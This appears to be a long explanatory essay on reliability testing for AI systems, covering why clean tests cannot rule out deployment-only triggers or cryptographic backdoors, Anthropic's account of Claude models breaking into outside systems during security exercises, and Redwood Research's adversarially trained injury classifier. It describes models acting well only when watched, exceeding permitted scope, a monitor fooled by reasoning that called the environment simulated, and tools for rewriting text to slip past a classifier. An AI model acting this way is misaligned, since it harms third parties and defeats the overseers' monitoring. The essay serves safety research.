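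Evaluators can also choose test inputs based on earlier results. In the worst case, this doesn't help because the triggers have no pattern and the model's other answers give no clue to them, so m chosen inputs hit a trigger with probability at most m × a. Real failures usually have a pattern, like the arithmetic errors that clustered on the fraction 2/7, and adversarial training depends on finding it.

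The problem is more serious if a system behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The trigger is then the absence of a test, so a is close to 0 and b is close to 1. Clean trials show how the system behaves in tests, and running more of them reveals nothing about its behavior elsewhere. A model could do this without deception, by responding to an incidental difference such as test questions being tidier than real ones. In the malign case, it behaves well because its developers are watching, as the humans do in Christiano's story about aliens.

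Srivastava shows that an extreme version is possible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The trigger for the dangerous behavior can depend on a secret that is available only in deployment. No evaluator with realistic computing power can then tell the dangerous model from a safe one by its answers more than negligibly better than by guessing. The proof shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Evaluators who can look inside the model may do better if they have samples of inputs from deployment and a probe that detects the trigger more reliably than chance.

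### When average performance is enough

Christiano's low-stakes setting is the exception, because only average behavior matters there. His 2021 essay gives an upper bound on the total shortfall from an ideal system, equal to a constant times ρ × k × √T. Here T is the number of inputs the system receives, and it gives one output at each step. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves ideally from then on. Then ρ, the most harm that one decision can do, is an upper limit on the difference in U_t between any two outputs. The training delay is k, so by the time the system makes decision t + k, its developers have trained it on everything up to step t.

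The argument is simplest for k = 1. Because U_t assumes ideal behavior after step t, the total shortfall is the sum of what each decision loses on its own:

[U₁(y₁*) − U₁(y₁)] + … + [U_T(y_T*) − U_T(y_T)]

where y_t* is the output of the ideal system. After each decision, developers take a step of gradient descent to improve the model. Small steps adapt slowly to new inputs, which costs an amount proportional to 1/s, where s is the step size. Large steps overreact to individual examples, which costs an amount proportional to s × T. The best compromise is a step size proportional to 1/√T, and both costs are then proportional to √T. Nothing in this argument requires the inputs to keep the same distribution.

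The proof covers only convex losses. Christiano expects a similar result for neural networks, partly because any difficulty gradient descent has in finding a good model also limits the ideal model he compares it with. He also assumes that developers can compute U_t, in order to separate the problem of choosing a good training objective from the problem of preventing catastrophes. In practice they can't compute it, since the consequences of a decision may take years to appear.

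Suppose each decision is worth 1 and can do at most 1 unit of harm, and retraining takes 100 decisions to catch up. Leaving out the constant factor, the bound after 100 million decisions is 1 × 100 × 10,000 = 1 million, or 1% of the total value. After 10 billion decisions, the bound is 0.1% of the total value.

If one decision among the 100 million can destroy everything, ρ is 100 million and the bound becomes 10¹⁴, a million times more than there is to lose. Even a system that destroys everything on its first day satisfies that bound. With these values of k and T, the bound is informative only if ρ is below 100, meaning that any single decision can do less harm than 100 ordinary decisions are worth. Retraining after a mistake is useful only if there is still something to protect and the developers still control the training.

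A low-stakes world can still end in disaster, because many small harms add up. A billion decisions that each do 0.001 worth of damage do as much damage as one catastrophe of 1,000,000. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Things could still get steadily worse in that world if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing. An average would reveal this kind of harm only if it accurately measured the right quantity. Eliminating catastrophic decisions is therefore necessary in a high-stakes setting but not sufficient for safety.

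### What generalization and prior knowledge can add

The 3/n rule limits what failure-free tests alone can demonstrate, but it does not estimate how often a system fails. A system that has passed only 1,000 tests may be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which were complex and software-based but reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year before a large outage in January 1990. Nobody tests a calculator on every possible sum, because the same few circuits handle all of them. A neural network might likewise learn a general rule that holds far beyond its tests.

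It is hard to know beforehand whether a system that performs well on average will also avoid rare failures. A bridge that holds a heavy load will also hold a lighter one, but digital systems often lack this continuity. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures tend to come from specific and unobvious combinations of events. Success on one input may therefore be little evidence that the system will succeed on a similar one.

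Evidence from outside the tests can support stronger claims. Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a limited prior belief from an assessor, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 100 million. Many probability distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion after the test. If the test produces no failures, that distribution puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly one in 100 million and the other 10% on a rate just above the one the assessor wants to rule out.

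The 3/n rule requires about 3 million trials without a failure to conclude, with 95% probability, that a system fails at most once in a million uses.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in 100 million | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that, with relatively high initial confidence, the method could make it feasible to test self-driving cars. But strong prior knowledge doesn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. For a target failure rate of 10⁻¹¹, starting with 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹³ would still require about 75 billion trials without a failure. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too demanding to verify in practice.

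The prior confidence also needs justification, and a good record with earlier products provides only a little. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, a development method that has succeeded in all of its first ten projects has an 11/12 chance of succeeding in the next, or about an 8% chance of failing. A mathematical proof can justify more confidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

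Simple safety mechanisms are more promising. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a subsystem that only has to bring a car to a safe stop might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. Adding such layers reduces failures less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them.

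Poor records can also weaken the argument. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor's log shows four errors in 50,000 decisions but not their type, the assessor can't tell whether the errors were unnecessary braking or missed dangers. The paper finds that even cautious attempts to use such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

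### Rare incidents in a very large set of records

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the models had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

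Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. That rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted, since most of the 481 million had nothing to do with such exercises. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. It included six of the seven runs, or about one transcript in 23,500.

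Anthropic then built simulated exercises with similar conditions that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. Still, the contrast fits the argument about triggers, since a failure can be very rare across all records and common in one situation. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution, and it found no sign of misbehavior this severe in its audits before release.

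In the incidents, the models mostly acted as if their targets were simulated or part of the exercise. These are not examples of models behaving well because they had noticed a test. In the simulated runs, the models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic doubts that Mythos 5 entirely believed what it said about this, but has only weak evidence for that doubt.

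The investigation also shows that the measured failure rate can depend heavily on how outcomes are judged. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Before release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle and one without them. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behavior.

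## How Redwood Research built a filter for injurious text

In August 2021, Redwood Research, a new organization with six full-time technical staff, set out to train a system that would continue short pieces of fiction without ever describing someone getting injured. Describing an injury stood in for causing a catastrophe. The idea came from Paul Christiano, a member of Redwood's board, and the project was in effect a small, practical version of the problem he had posed in 2016.

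Christiano wrote in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project* (November 2021) that the filter should ideally have no false negatives, but that in practice Redwood wanted as many nines of reliability as it could get, and that readers should think of 10 to 30. Ten nines would mean missing one injury in 10 billion. By the 3/n rule, confirming that would take about 30 billion labeled injuries without a miss. Redwood later put the cost of 30,000 labels at about $10,000, so the test would cost about $10 billion. Buck Shlegeris, who described the plan for Redwood in September 2021, was unsure how many nines to aim for, but suggested enough that reaching them would require "something novel and interesting".

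### Why injuries

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which reports the project, describes the rule against injuries as an arbitrary choice. The team wanted a task that small models could do well and non-experts could judge, so that they could push reliability to a level that machine-learning researchers rarely study.

The task also had to require human judgment, because developers will probably have no formal specification of the real catastrophes either. Ziegler said in the AXRP interview that if researchers had an automatic checker, they would be tempted to use it far more often than they could consult people, and so to rely on methods that won't work for the real problem.

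Redwood Research was thinking of a future system that must never, for example, kill everyone or deceive its creators. Its developers might have a slow way to recognize such behavior, like having a person carefully examine each output. They would then need a fast classifier that never passes a dangerous output as safe, even if it rejects many harmless ones. Christiano also thought that recognizing an obvious injury, like refraining from killing people, was a very easy task. A model shouldn't have to learn much about the world to do either, yet ordinary training leaves it unreliable on rare inputs.

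Christiano divided alignment risk into two parts. An AI system might do something terrible that people can't recognize until it is too late, or it might behave well while people are in control and turn on them after deployment. The injury project addressed only the second risk. One possible remedy for that risk is adversarial training on simulated opportunities to do harm. Developers may not always want to train on the failures they find, because the system could overfit to them, but he thought they would certainly want to know about the failures.

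He conceded that the injury filter differs in one deep way from the system he worries about, because the filter fails by accident, while that system would wait for a chance to cause harm. He thought this made the project less useful by a factor closer to 2 than to 100. He also warned that he might be biased, since the project was his idea.

Redwood at first tried not to count mistakes that classifiers made because they didn't understand the text. In one snippet, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the completion mentions only that a few of them "were successful". Some of Redwood's classifiers accepted it. When Shlegeris had smaller language models continue the story, they wrote as if nothing bad had happened to Fil. He concluded that these models hadn't understood the sentence, so he didn't treat accepting it as an egregious failure. He wasn't sure this was the right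 rule, because a cautious filter should arguably reject whatever it doesn't understand. The definition in the paper has no such exemption.

### The setting and its relation to DRO

A high-stakes reliability setting, as Ziegler and colleagues define it, has three parts:

- **A baseline system** π, which takes an input x and produces an output y.
- **A catastrophe predicate** c(x, y), which is true if the output is catastrophic. Developers can safely evaluate it on any example during training, but it is too slow or expensive to run on every output in deployment. If it weren't, they could simply use it as the filter.
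- **An average-case performance metric** R(π) = E[r(x, π(x))], where r scores a single output and the mean is over ordinary inputs.

The goal is to modify the system so that it causes catastrophes much less often while R stays nearly the same. The catastrophe rate has to be low on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones, because a deceptive system could fail on either. It could misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably never catch it, or it could wait for an input that shows the system has been deployed.

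Developers could in principle merge the predicate into the metric r by giving catastrophes a very negative score. Ziegler and colleagues keep them separate so that ordinary training can improve r while methods for rare failures target a simple yes-or-no question. Christiano's 2016 model makes the same separation, and the paper's setting is close to his, with hired labelers as the oracle.

In the final conference version, Ziegler and colleagues write that a company might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions. Since very low failure rates are hard to measure, they propose instead measuring the failure rate on inputs designed to cause failures and how hard it is to find a new input of that kind.

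An earlier version of the paper has a short paragraph relating the work to distributionally robust optimization (DRO). In it, Ziegler and colleagues compare their choice of a simple task to the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. They say they were interested in worst-case performance, while DRO deals with average performance under specific classes of distribution shift. The conference version omits this paragraph.

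Redwood trained the filter without CVaR or a DRO objective, but shared two techniques with that research. It repeated injurious examples up to five times to bring the two classes closer to balance, much as equal sampling does for groups. It also trained on slightly perturbed inputs, which resembles the method of Sinha and colleagues. Despite these similarities, the paper gives no evidence that the project grew out of DRO.

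Redwood experimented with the loss function. The usual loss falls by the same amount when an injurious example's score rises from 1% to 2% as when it rises from 50% to 100%, since both double the score. If the filter rejects everything scoring at or above 2%, only the first change affects whether it rejects the example. The researchers designed losses that put more weight on such changes, but in informal comparisons the resulting classifiers behaved much like those trained with the usual loss.

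### The generator and the classifier

The stories came from a 300-gigabyte archive of fanfiction.net, a website where amateurs publish fiction about existing characters. Redwood fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to imitate them. By mistake, it used only the alphabetically first part of the archive, which included about 4,300 stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*. Where a story called for the narrator's name, the generator wrote "Alex" about 70% of the time. Redwood kept this generator because all the labels it had paid for were on the generator's sentences. Ziegler acknowledged on AXRP that this may have narrowed the range of injuries in the data.

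A snippet consists of a three-sentence prompt and a one-sentence completion. Only about 2.4% of random completions contain an injury, so Redwood looked for passages that were likely to lead to one. One rule picked out sentences with the word "sliced" and a word for a weapon, but no word for food. Redwood then replaced the original sentence with one from the generator and sent the snippet to labelers. This produced 166,210 labeled snippets for the initial training set, 10% of them injurious.

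More than 100 people labeled snippets, though 25 of them did over 95% of the work. They labeled each snippet "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". A "Yes" required a new injury to a living person or animal, or evidence that an existing injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. Labelers had eight pages of guidance on difficult cases, under which injuries to vampires counted but injuries to skeletons didn't. In training, Redwood treated every "Unsure" as injurious to make the classifier more cautious.

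The classifier was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a language model suited to analyzing text. Redwood fine-tuned it to give each snippet a score between 0 and 1. For each of the final classifiers, Redwood trained 25 versions with different learning rates and random seeds and kept the one with the lowest false negative rate on held-out data.

The complete system works by rejection sampling. The generator writes a completion and the classifier scores it. If the score is above the threshold, the generator writes another, and after 100 rejections the system outputs nothing.

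This procedure makes dangerous prompts matter more than their numbers suggest. For a given prompt, let q be the share of the generator's completions that are injurious, m the fraction of those that the classifier misses, and s the fraction of harmless completions that it accepts. Ignoring the limit of 100 attempts, the chance that the output contains an injury is

qm / (qm + (1 − q)s)

Suppose the classifier accepts 0.1% of injurious sentences (m) and 70% of harmless ones (s). For a prompt where 2.4% of the generator's sentences are injurious (q), the chance that the final output is injurious is about one in 28,000. For a battle scene with q = 90%, it is about one in 79, because the classifier has to reject many injurious sentences before the generator produces a harmless one, and it could wrongly accept any of them.

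### Three ways to attack the classifier

People could easily fool a classifier trained only on the initial snippets. Redwood therefore turned to adversarial training, with examples from three sources.

| Source of examples | Snippets for training | Share that labelers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

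Of these 18,910 snippets, only about 6,400 were injurious and so exposed real mistakes.

Contractors wrote the handwritten examples by typing a prompt and a completion into a website that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it was injurious and it scored below 0.05. At that score, the training loss on an injurious snippet is −ln 0.05, or about 3, compared with 0.69 at a score of 0.5. The classifier could therefore learn a good deal from each submitted snippet, and the limit was still high enough for contractors to meet.

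Ziegler and colleagues let contractors write sentences that the generator would almost never produce, partly because restricting them would have slowed the work. The theoretical reason was that a powerful future system might deliberately look for gaps in its filter, so developers should close even the gaps that today's generators would never expose.

GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, then paraphrased the handwritten snippets. Redwood prompted it with four worked examples and instructions to change names and details while keeping any implied injury. Redwood kept 5 to 10 paraphrases of each snippet that the classifier accepted. Ziegler and colleagues admit that using a bigger model could count as cheating, because developers of the most powerful system will have no bigger one to use. They consider this a minor problem. Most of the paraphrases were not injurious, so people still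 had to supply the correct labels, and they can check a sentence much faster than they can invent one.

With the rewriting tool, contractors started from an injurious snippet and edited it until the classifier accepted it. Clicking on a word opened a menu of replacements. A second language model, trained to fill in blanks, suggested the replacements, and the tool sorted them by how much each would lower the classifier's score. For "sword", the menu included "katana", "machete" and "hammer". The tool also highlighted the words most likely to affect the score, which it found by calculating the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the numbers that represent each word.

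The contractor still had to make sure that the edited text described an injury. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten tried the tool on a scene in which a plane drops a nuclear bomb. Describing the explosion as a spreading flower of light brought the score to 38%. Further changes, such as naming the plane "the Chrysalis", lowered the score to 0.75%, just below the threshold of 0.8%, and the text still more or less described an explosion. When he accepted the tool's top suggestion for every highlighted word in another sentence, the score also dropped sharply, but the result made no sense.

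Contractors' early rewrites were often too ambiguous to be useful. Labelers judged 40% of them injurious and were unsure about another 30%. After the contractors received feedback, those shares changed to 70% and 20%. Partway through both the handwritten and the tool-assisted rounds, Redwood switched to a retrained classifier, hoping to make contractors find new kinds of mistakes.

### Setting the threshold

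Redwood wanted the lowest threshold that barely affected the stories' quality. It measured quality as the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the filtered system's completion to an unfiltered one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% means filtering does not reduce quality.

Raters compared between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered completions for each prompt, because collecting new ratings for every possible threshold would have been slow. For any threshold, the researchers could then calculate how often the completions scoring below it had won their comparisons. They chose the lowest threshold for which the 95% confidence interval for quality stayed above 48%. Depending on the classifier, this was between 0.0017 and 0.0021.

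This test is lenient on dangerous scenes because, as Redwood Research had found, fewer than 1% of random excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury. A filter that lost every comparison on 1% of prompts and broke even on the rest would still score 49.5%. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well the system writes fight scenes, where the filter intervenes most often.

The final thresholds were also about 25 times lower than the 0.05 that contractors' training examples had to score below. The easier target yielded more examples, but Ziegler and colleagues note that they may be less representative of the mistakes that get past the stricter filter.

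### No free lunch

Unlabeled snippets cost almost nothing but labels were expensive, so Redwood wanted to label the snippets its classifier was most likely to get wrong. Shlegeris kept running into an obstacle that he called "no free lunch" in his account for Redwood Research: any method that can identify a classifier's likely mistakes can also be used in deployment to improve the classifier.

Sending labelers the completions that the main classifier accepts but another model flags as dangerous is probably an efficient way to find mistakes. But if the other model detects dangers that the classifier misses, developers could run both and reject whatever either one flags. An acceptance is also suspect if the classifier has already rejected 99 other completions of the same prompt, as the formula for rejection sampling suggests. The system could account for this by becoming stricter after each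 rejection.

Shlegeris allowed one exception, for labeling completions that the classifier only just accepts. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, completions scored as 99.1% likely to be safe are nine times as likely to be unsafe as those scored at 99.9%. Using this difference in deployment would amount to choosing a stricter threshold.

Searching for mistakes can still be useful despite this argument. Running several models on every output takes a lot of compute, so developers may prefer to use them during training and teach a single model to reproduce their combined judgment. The argument also doesn't apply to human attackers, because the system can't consult their knowledge in deployment.

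It is more of a problem for automatic attackers. Redwood tried training a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed, but many were harmless sentences that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and the outputs lacked variety. In May 2022 Redwood argued that an adversary built from the same base model as the classifier should have roughly the same knowledge. If it could reliably write injuries that the classifier accepted, the classifier should have been able to learn to recognize them. Redwood later added a note that it no longer completely stood by this reasoning. Ziegler told AXRP that the claim was a little overstated, because an adversary can lead people to label examples where the classifier is weak, and those labels are new information. He still didn't expect an adversary to beat the classifier reliably without such data.

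### The second step

Rejection sampling is slow because the system may have to run both models many times for one sentence. Redwood originally planned a second step, distilling the filter into the generator by using reinforcement learning, with the classifier supplying the reward, to train a single model that avoided describing injuries by itself. Progress would be easy to measure, because checking an output with the classifier costs far less than asking a person. But the new generator would get no penalty for injuries the classifier missed. Christiano was unsure whether it would be harder to learn a reliable classifier or to verify that a generator always satisfied it.

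By May 2022 Redwood Research had decided that the second step was not very important, since its main benefit would be speed. Developers could probably gain that speed more easily by using ordinary reinforcement learning until 99.9% of the generator's completions passed the filter, then building the classifier into the generator as an extra output. Only one completion in 1,000 would need replacing, which would add about 0.1% to the computation. Redwood had not built such a model, and the doubts it later expressed apply to this proposal too. In the system it published, the generator is as likely to propose an injury as before, and only the classifier blocks it.

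## What the injury filter achieved and how it was judged

Redwood's filter let through two or three of the 2,447 injuries in its main test. A classifier with no adversarial training did about as well as the fully adversarially trained one. Adversarial training made a clear difference only when people deliberately tried to fool the classifier, when it roughly doubled the time they needed.

### Results on ordinary stories

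Ziegler and colleagues compared four classifiers. They trained the baseline only on the initial story snippets. For the other three, they added adversarial examples one source at a time, so the final classifier also trained on the handwritten snippets, the GPT-3 paraphrases and the tool-assisted rewrites. They removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added. This kept each training set at 166,210 labeled snippets, so having more data could not explain a better result.

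The test set consisted of 100,033 new snippets from random passages, without the earlier preference for violent ones. Two people labeled each snippet and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.4% of the snippets injurious.

| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate of the filtered system | 95% confidence interval | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
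| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% | 25.5% |
| With handwritten examples | 3 | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases too | 2 | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites too (final) | 2 | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% | 24.5% |

With the baseline classifier, a million sentences from the filtered system would contain about 30 injuries, compared with about 24,000 without a filter.

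That is between four and five nines, compared with fewer than two for the unfiltered generator. Christiano's 10 to 30 nines referred to the share of injuries caught. The result looks worse by that measure, because missing two injuries in 2,447 is only about three nines. Ten nines would require a miss rate about 8 million times lower.

Most of this reliability came from the strict threshold. Each classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets and 50–60% of the generator's proposals during rejection sampling. The second figure is higher because violent prompts need more attempts. Even so, raters preferred the filtered completions 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality. For 3 to 13 of the 5,000 prompts, 100 attempts produced no acceptable completion.

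A story can continue in many reasonable ways, so rejecting half the proposals reduces quality only a little. Ziegler told AXRP that he would expect a larger loss on tasks that leave less freedom. The quality test also covered only the next sentence, and a filter that steers every sentence away from injury might make a long story dull.

The table can't show whether adversarial training helped or hurt on ordinary text. The baseline and the final classifier missed the same number of snippets, and their estimated rates differ mainly because they missed different ones. If adversarial training had halved the true miss rate, from two per 100,000 snippets to one, an 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 2.4 million labeled snippets per classifier, with a separate test set for each.

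Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where misses are frequent enough to measure. The adversarially trained classifiers did not do noticeably worse than the others, although adversarial snippets had replaced about 11% of the final classifier's ordinary training data.

The four classifiers missed only four different snippets between them, and the researchers considered only one clearly injurious. In it, a character says she won't die forgotten, and the completion adds "Not like Alex." Only the final classifier caught it. All four missed a remark about remembering a "past life", which technically implies that someone died. The final classifier also missed a comment that a man hadn't looked so good the last time the speaker saw him, which could mean he was hurt or drunk. With so few misses, a single debatable label can change the estimated failure rate by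 half.

### Estimating the failure rate of the whole system

The labelers judged random completions from the generator, but the system outputs only completions that the classifier accepts. The share of accepted test snippets that are injurious is a biased estimate of the system's failure rate, because too few of those snippets come from dangerous prompts.

Suppose 99% of prompts are calm scenes and 1% are battles. For calm scenes, the classifier accepts 80% of completions, none of them injurious. For battles, it accepts 4%, and a quarter of those are injurious. Among 100,000 test snippets, each with its own prompt, the classifier accepts 79,200 calm ones and 40 from battles, of which 10 are injurious. Dividing the injurious snippets by all accepted snippets gives a failure rate of 10/79,240, or about 0.013%.

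In use, however, rejection sampling eventually gives nearly every battle prompt an output, and a quarter of those outputs are injurious. Since battles make up 1% of prompts, the true failure rate is 0.25%, about 20 times the simple estimate.

The remedy is to weight each accepted snippet by 1/a(x), where a(x) is the share of completions of its prompt x that the classifier accepts. With c = 1 for an injurious snippet and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate is

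failure rate ≈ (sum of c/a(x)) / (sum of 1/a(x))

Both sums must cover accepted snippets only, a restriction that the formula printed in the paper leaves out. In the example, each accepted calm snippet has a weight of 1.25 and each accepted battle snippet a weight of 25. The estimate is therefore

(10 × 25) / (79,200 × 1.25 + 40 × 25) = 250/100,000 = 0.25%

which is correct. The weights work because a prompt with an acceptance rate of 4% has only a 4% chance of appearing among the accepted test snippets. Counting it 25 times when it does appear restores its original share.

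Redwood estimated a(x) by generating 100 more completions of a prompt and running the classifiers on them. This let it use one set of labels for all four classifiers. Ziegler explained on AXRP that labeling each filtered system's outputs directly would have taken four times as many labels, and that the team had already collected the data when it noticed that the simple count was wrong.

The correction was small. For the baseline, simple counting gives a failure rate of about 0.0028% and the weighted estimate is 0.0030%, because the two injuries the baseline missed came from prompts with fairly high acceptance rates. Weights in the test ranged from 1 to 100, and a single missed injury on a prompt dangerous enough to have a weight of 100 would have added about 0.1 percentage points, more than 30 times the baseline's estimated failure rate.

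The confidence intervals don't account for such misses. Redwood calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test data and recalculating the failure rate each time. A resample can leave out the observed failures, so every interval starts at zero, but it can't contain a kind of failure that the original test didn't. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the true error bars are probably wider and that the failure rate could be substantially higher than they report.

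### Results under attack

For the attack test, contractors used the rewriting tool against the four finished classifiers. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without revealing which one it was. Each classifier therefore received about the same amount of attack time, and each contractor had a day to learn one classifier's weaknesses. Other contractors then checked whether the rewritten snippets described injuries. The researchers measured robustness as the total time spent attacking a classifier divided by the number of successful rewrites.

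A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The table gives the average time per successful example, with 95% confidence intervals, from the conference version of Ziegler and colleagues' paper.

| Attack | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

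Adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool by either method. The tool reduced the attack time by about a third against the baseline and about 40% against the final classifier. An earlier version of the paper reported a tenfold speedup, based on an informal trial with one contractor, who found an example every 20 minutes with the tool and one in 3.5 hours without it.

Redwood's eventual aim was a classifier so robust that finding any failure would be infeasible. A doubling is a small step toward that. Raising the time needed to find a failure from 26 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 12 more doublings, and the first was probably the easiest. One early reader of Redwood's results had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. A member of the team replied that the team had also hoped for more, and had made more progress on attacking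 classifiers than on defending them.

The researchers also tested every classifier on the rewrites written to fool the others. The final classifier caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier ones, while those that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well against its predecessors. This is good evidence that adversarial training closed some gaps without opening many new ones. If it had only replaced old gaps with new ones, the baseline should have caught many of the rewrites that fooled the final classifier.

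The successful attacks on later classifiers also seemed somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier for how severe and how certain the injury was, without knowing which classifier each snippet had fooled. In the worst example against the baseline, a character looks at someone's hand and says, "It's your only one!" In the worst example against the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father there, which implies that he has died. But the sample was small, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they could still produce direct descriptions of injury that the classifier accepted.

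### Redwood's reassessment

In his 2022 interview with AXRP, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He went further that September, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]* that the project had fallen well short of its original goal. Reaching that goal would have been the first demonstration that a deep-learning system could avoid, with extremely high reliability, a catastrophe that is hard to define formally. Ziegler also regretted that Redwood's first blog post had given a misleading impression of how much the project had achieved. Redwood added a note to that post saying that its tone was too positive.

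Two quick follow-up experiments contributed to this judgment. In one, Redwood checked how well the classifier had learned from its adversarial examples. Labelers had judged about two-thirds of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set injurious, but the classifier scored more than 99% of the set below 0.5. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it would therefore have missed nearly all of the injurious ones. dmz's explanation is that the model was small and could not learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

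This is compatible with the improvement under attack because the filter's threshold was only about 0.0018. A snippet whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.01 is now rejected, even though the classifier still gives it a 99% chance of being harmless. The classifier may have learned to give slightly higher scores to text that looked like the contractors' work without getting better at recognizing injuries. Ziegler suspects that this explains much of the measured gain.

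In the other follow-up, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, searched directly for a blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes using the rewriting tools. The prompt is a gentle scene about flowers and a walk in a garden. The completion begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continues with a string of unrelated phrases about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to get through the filter. Thomas needed several passes with the tool to produce the second half.

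Quintin Pope, a commenter, tried the same passage on GPT-3. The model answered incorrectly when he simply asked whether the passage contained violence or injury, but correctly when he prompted it to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he would expect a different model to get this example right, because he had built the example to fool Redwood's classifier. He thought the important question was how easily an attacker with the same tools could find a failure in any given model. Pope agreed that attacking a classifier that reasons step by step would be interesting, but pointed out that the tools would be hard to adapt because such a classifier doesn't produce a single score whose gradient they can follow.

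dmz proposes three explanations for the weak results:

- **The training examples were too mild.** Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a woman who has just slit someone's throat remarks that her companion made it look easy yesterday. Rewarding contractors for blatant injuries might have removed the worst failures.
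- **Redwood retrained too rarely.** It updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, and many of them repeated the same simple tricks. Frequent retraining would have made each trick stop working sooner. Eventually, only examples that looked like ordinary stories would have fooled the classifier, and training on those might have improved it everywhere.
- **The classifier could fail through incompetence.** Any injury it didn't understand could get through. A larger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but that would have taught researchers little about alignment.

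Redwood's main worry is a system that causes a catastrophe through skill, for example by hacking the data center it runs in and showing its operators false readings. Avoiding the catastrophe should be easy for such a system, since it only has to refrain from doing something difficult. To study a closer equivalent, Redwood could have counted only vividly described injuries as failures and trained the generator itself to avoid them. A generator too weak to describe an injury vividly would then almost never fail, and one that could should be able to learn not to.

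Ziegler said on AXRP that Redwood tested the classifier on the same broad definition of injury that it used in training, so ambiguous hints counted as failures in both. He would have preferred a narrow definition for the test and a wider one for training. That safety margin would have let the classifier make mistakes on borderline cases without failing the test.

These explanations are plausible, but Redwood did not test them by repeating the project. dmz calls them informed speculation and says the results are not a convincing negative finding either, because poor training choices could explain them. The results are evidence that robustness doesn't come easily to a team that makes many mistakes, but we can learn little from them about what better execution on a more suitable task could achieve. When a commenter asked why Redwood wasn't continuing with the improvements, Ziegler answered that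 making them would basically mean starting over, and that the team could learn faster on simpler tasks where a program can check the answers.

### Was the failure predictable?

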